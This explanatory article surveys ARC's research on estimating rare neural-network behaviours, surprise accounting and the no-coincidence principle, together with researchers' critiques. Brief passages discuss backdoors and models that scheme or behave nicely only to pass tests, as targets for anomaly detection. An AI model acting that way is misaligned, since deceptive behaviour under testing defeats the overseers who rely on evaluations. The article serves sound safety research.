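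There isn't much to gain in cases like that one, so the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better when there is a lot of structure to exploit. If a catastrophe required three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, someone who knew this structure could estimate the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

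The principle as stated doesn't include a way to find the advice. ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which a second algorithm tracks the network during training and builds up the advice in about the same time as the training takes. If that worked, it would roughly double the computation needed for training.

### Random networks

The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function such as ReLU. The goal is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs.

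Their method tracks the probability distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The method keeps cumulants up to order K and ignores the rest. In a network of width n, the mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

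In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, so a rough approximation is enough. But a neuron's variance is not small, and the same approximation leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle such terms separately. When they removed this fix and a related one, making the network wider no longer helped.

They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor of n. The proof applies to networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to become less efficient than sampling when K reached 4.

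These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron would cross a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method was still within 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

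ARC has also tried problems outside neural networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula and how much space a set of random half-spaces has in common. Its method for estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s (the determinant's formula without the minus signs) does less well against sampling.

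Depth remains a problem. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any method, though ARC strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling. Some entries did well with methods closer to sampling. On the first phase's networks, 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a compute-adjusted score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling, achieved by running every network on the same carefully chosen set of inputs. For the second phase, with 1,024 neurons and 16 layers, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that gives 75% weight to a mechanistic estimate and 25% to sampling. These entries show that sampling is still useful on deep networks, even random ones,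 though they don't refute ARC's prediction about the best possible algorithm.

### Trained networks

ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. An estimator can safely ignore most high-order cumulants in a random network, but training can make particular ones important. The estimator would then need advice about which ones to track. One idea is to get this advice from a compressed description of the weights.

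ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks was on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights had been trained. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress but no full solution. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described experiments on small transformer language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but more sophisticated sampling methods did better than both.

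The 432-parameter network is difficult because it is both trained and recurrent. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. Nobody seems to have published a solution to the AlgZoo challenge by early December 2026. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and using it in an estimate. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

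## What the score leaves undefined

### The price of a fact

In the circuit example, noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit. When a reader asked where that figure came from, Hilton replied that it depends on a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of reference class, the set of possible circuits used to judge how surprising a fact is. In the example, the class contains every circuit with the same layout, and coin flips decide the type of each gate and whether each possible NOT gate is present. In 2024 Hilton called this arbitrariness one obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting and said that a paper ARC was preparing would explore the issue but not resolve it.

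The total surprise depends on the class used. Suppose gates could also be NANDs or NORs (ANDs or ORs with the output flipped), with all four types equally likely. The final OR would then add 2 bits, as would each of the seven facts about counterpart gates, so the full explanation would total 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits instead of 23. Hilton's stopping test would still work, because the construction would also have to pick each of those gates from four types, which takes 31 bits of optimization in total. But if two explanations of the same model use different classes, their totals aren't comparable. Hilton wants to allow explanations that combine several classes, and perhaps "subjective" ones that match no precise probability distribution.

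For a trained network, the obvious class is the distribution of random weights at the start of training. That would explain why ARC counted 1 bit for the sign of each weight in its smallest network. It is much less clear how often random weights would produce a neuron that tracks a maximum.

The same reader pointed out that the 1 bit doesn't include the information needed to specify which gate is an OR. The circuit has 15 gates, so picking one takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. Hilton's reply didn't address this. One could argue that surprise measures how unlikely a fact was, regardless of how long it takes to state. That seems fine for the final gate, which anyone would look at early on, but worse for an automated search through millions of facts, some of which will look helpful by luck. Statisticians correct for this when they test many hypotheses at once, and adding bits for the gate's location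 would be a similar correction.

### Two older scores

ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models of a dataset. It is usually written as k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Halved and converted to bits, it becomes

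(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

The second term has the same form as the surprise given the explanation. The first term adds ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, because n data points typically determine a parameter to within about 1/√n, and writing it to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. If we treat the circuit's 256 outputs as the data, each parameter adds 4 bits. But "these two gates are of opposite types" has only two possible values, so 1 bit is enough for it, and the two scores therefore assign different numbers of bits to similar things.

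Minimum description length, as Hilton noted, is for choosing a model, not for explaining one we already have. But we could still use description length for the narrower job of deciding how much each fact that an explanation relies on adds to its score.

### Three candidate prices

A researcher outside ARC has proposed description length as one of three possible measures, alongside information gain and the amount of computation. The proposal applies them to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers.

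Suppose z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent standard normal inputs, a = z₁ + z₂, b = z₁ + z₃, and the output is ab. If we presume that a and b are independent, we estimate the average output as 0 × 0 = 0. The true average is 1, because a and b share z₁ and so have a covariance of 1. An explanation here is a list of the pairs whose covariance the estimator should track. If the list contains (a, b), the estimate is right.

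Description length is 1 bit for each entry in the list. Information gain is the average of log₂(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of the circuit's internal values with and without the explanation. For two normally distributed values with correlation ρ, this equals −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). Compute is the work of running the estimator, which grows with each covariance it tracks.

| Price | a and b share one input | a and b always equal | Two logic gates of opposite types |
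|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.21 bits | Infinite | 1 bit |
| Computational cost | One more covariance | One more covariance | Carrying the correlation forward |

In the second column, b is z₁ + z₂, the same as a. Information gain is infinite in this case because two independent continuous quantities have no chance of being exactly equal. For logic gates, the first two measures agree. Without the explanation, each combination of types for a pair of gates has a probability of 1/4. If we know that the types are opposite, two combinations remain, with a probability of 1/2 each, so each pair adds log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The seven pairs in Hilton's circuit add up to 7 bits under either measure, so we can't use this example to decide which one is right.

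Description length depends on what the estimator can already do, which leaves a loophole. For a circuit with m wires, a full table of covariances to track has m² entries, but an estimator with a built-in option to track all of them needs only 1 bit to turn it on. An estimator could also have an option to run the circuit on every input and report the results. Hilton's circuit would then have a total surprise of 1 bit, though nobody would understand the circuit any better. Counting computational cost closes this loophole because it includes the 256 runs. But we measure it in operations, not bits, which is the same problem proofs have, since their length and tightness have different units.

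The researcher suggests using bits to choose between explanations for the same estimator, and computation to compare estimators. They hope someone will unify the three measures, but after many failed attempts to connect information gain to description length, they were "skeptical (and very confused)" about whether information gain is a reasonable measure at all.

The surprise given the explanation is also hard to define outside the Boolean example. Hilton added it up over all 256 inputs, but a network that takes continuous inputs has infinitely many. If we add it up over N sampled inputs instead, the sum grows with N while the surprise of the explanation stays the same. For a large enough N, adding any fact that improves the predictions at all lowers the total surprise. ARC's definition doesn't specify N.

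### Training an explanation alongside the model

Loopholes are more serious under ARC's 2024 plan to fit explanations automatically, since gradient descent will tend to find whatever keeps the total surprise low. For a real network, the explanation's free parameters might belong to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of data, here the model's internal values. ARC expects to adjust these parameters while the model is training, so that the explanation can account for how training shaped the model, including any backdoor. ARC would then use the explanation to check properties of the model, or for applications such as mechanistic anomaly detection.

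Even without a loophole, the best-scoring explanation may be the wrong one for detecting anomalies. The researcher who proposed the three prices gives roughly this example. Part A of a model is enough to produce good performance, part B interferes with A, and part C makes up for B. The best-scoring explanation mentions only A. If a strange input gets a good result through part D instead of C, the explanation still predicts a good result from A alone, and nobody notices the anomaly.

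When a behavior is too rare to sample, one option is to start from a weaker fact that sampling can support. Hilton suggested instead explaining the model's overall loss first, then fine-tuning the explanation with an objective that focuses on the rare cases. ARC was already considering objectives other than surprise accounting for this.

### Which facts need explaining

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks ARC's plan is most likely to fail because of empirical regularities, facts that a model learned from data and that have no further explanation inside the model. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he accepts that an explanation must take some of these for granted, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". But if it can also take for granted that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it will be useless for catching a model that behaves nicely only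 to pass tests.

In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line between the two. The search for an explanation would get a set percentage of the computation used to train the model, and a good objective would direct it to the most important facts first. Matolcsi calls this problem capacity allocation and doubts that anyone knows how to solve it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards such connections could use all its computation rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it reaches anything related to deception. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation only needs to know as much as the model knows. Matolcsi isn't sure that this means anything, especially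 for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number.

One commenter replied that gradient descent already solves the same problem when it trains a model, since nobody specifies which facts the model should memorize and which it should derive. If the objective for explanations works in a parallel way, an explanation should take as given only what the model takes as given, which excludes a decision to deceive because the model derives it. Matolcsi answered that the explanation's task is harder than the model's. The explanation has to account for scheming, which may contribute nothing to the model's performance, without using its limited capacity on everything else that contributes nothing.

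Hilton at first thought ARC could pursue a formal framework for explanations without settling this question. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any model that could be dangerously misaligned will have learned from real data. Hilton could find only one exception, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and didn't find it compelling. Hilton still expects empirical regularities to be easier to deal with once ARC has a precise notion of an explanation.

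In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in the same thread. ARC used to imagine that an explanation of a chess-playing network might assume that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, so it should be able to calculate how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. An explanation can assume only facts about outside data, and simpler facts are better. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, whereas the claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

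According to the same reply, explanations no longer need capacity allocation. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC wants one explanation of roughly that size that covers all the structure the network learned. The estimator computes the unstructured details, and gets more of them right the longer it runs. This keeps bits and computation as separate quantities, which seems more sensible to me than combining them into one, but it leaves open how to compare a short explanation that needs a slow estimator with a long explanation that needs a fast one. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. It hopes that the facts it needs to predict the model's loss will be enough, but hasn't tested this.

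Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, saw little evidence that independence assumptions are the right foundation for understanding networks. Vaintrob compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to build all of physics on cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells. In Vaintrob's view, surprise accounting is useful for grading an explanation once we have an interpretation of the network and good independence assumptions, but it doesn't help us find them. For example, ARC had no guess about which assumptions would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that generates images.

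Hilton called this probably the best critique ARC had received, and didn't claim to have fully rebutted it. Hilton defended looking for mathematical explanations instead of verbal ones, partly because verbal ones had rarely beaten simple baselines at practical tasks. But Hilton agreed that ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas. Vaintrob thought it was too demanding to judge explanations by their practical use, since by that standard Darwin would have deserved no credit for the theory of evolution until someone used it to breed better crops.

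### Does every surprise have an explanation?

ARC's whole approach assumes that if something happens that would be extremely unlikely by default, there must be a structural reason. This is called the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to Matolcsi, ARC also believes that the explanation, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement it explains.

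Vaintrob partly retracted the earlier criticism in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), after realizing how much depends on this principle. Suppose a part of a circuit always outputs 0. It might depend on only three input bits, in which case it had a 1 in 2⁸ chance of giving 0 for all eight combinations. Or it might check cases of the Riemann hypothesis and always output 0 because the hypothesis is true. A complete theory of such reasons would have to combine statistics with proofs, which Vaintrob now considers an interesting problem. But Vaintrob expects any very general version of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and encryption can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without the key.

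The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, and they have formalized the proof. The hypothesis shows why ARC cares about explanations that aren't proofs. If each whole number is given the value +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum of these values up to N grows hardly faster than √N. We would expect this if the values were coin flips. That heuristic argument takes one sentence, whereas Alpöge calls the proof "incredibly long".

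The Hadamard conjecture is more awkward for ARC. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4. Matolcsi reports that ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for the conjecture and failed to find one, which commits ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that such an argument exists and everyone has missed it.

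The default estimate is far too low. There are 2^(n²) grids of size n and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows, and two random rows are orthogonal with probability of about √(2/(πn)). If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 668 would be about 2^(−670,000). Yet in August 2026 Alpöge and others, again with Claude, found one of that size, which had been the smallest unresolved case, and resolved every other missing size up to 2000. Nechita (2026) points out in *New Hadamard matrices* that anyone can check such a matrix with a few lines of code, but that it comes with no explanation of how the team found it. The new matrices make the conjecture more plausible, but they don't give ARC the argument it needs.

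A version of the principle has been proved for a much simpler problem. Hilton describes a result about graphs with three groups of vertices, where the surprising fact is an unusual number of triangles. For every large enough graph of this kind, some advice, with a length proportional to the number of edges, will make a fast checking algorithm accept. For a random graph, the chance that any such advice exists tends to zero. The checker has to run in linear time, because with more time it could count the triangles. Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to other polygons.

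Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, divides the assumption into two claims in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually said 10–20% in 2025, while Matolcsi's own estimate was about 0%.

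Cryptography makes the second bet harder. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's workaround is to watch the training process and record structure as it appears.

### A language for structure

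ARC then needs a way to write that structure down. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer says its best guess is some type of compression, based on Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Unusual objects have lower complexity, because we can describe them by their position in a list of objects with the same unusual property. Hilton's circuit has 15 gate types and 30 places for a possible NOT gate, so it takes 45 bits to write down. If we know that its halves mirror each other, 22 bits are enough. The 23 bits we save are the same ones that surprise accounting counts for the explanation.

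Complexity alone doesn't measure structure. A random string has close to the highest possible complexity, but the only important thing about it is that it's random. Sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks typical. For Hilton's circuit, that set could be all mirrored circuits with the same layout. A program for mirrored circuits stays short however large the circuit is, while the surprise of the explanation grows with every pair of gates. Sophistication therefore can't replace the explanation's surprise in the score, but it might provide an efficient way to write the explanation.

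Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully describe its weights. But we would have to repeat the whole training run to use that description. Winer suggests supplementing it with a longer program that runs faster, then an even longer and faster one, and so on. Limits on running time also make it possible to calculate Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication, which no algorithm can do otherwise. However, the result can depend on the limit, so someone has to choose one, much as Hilton had to choose a reference class. Winer describes many of these ideas as half-baked, and ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure they would need to cover.
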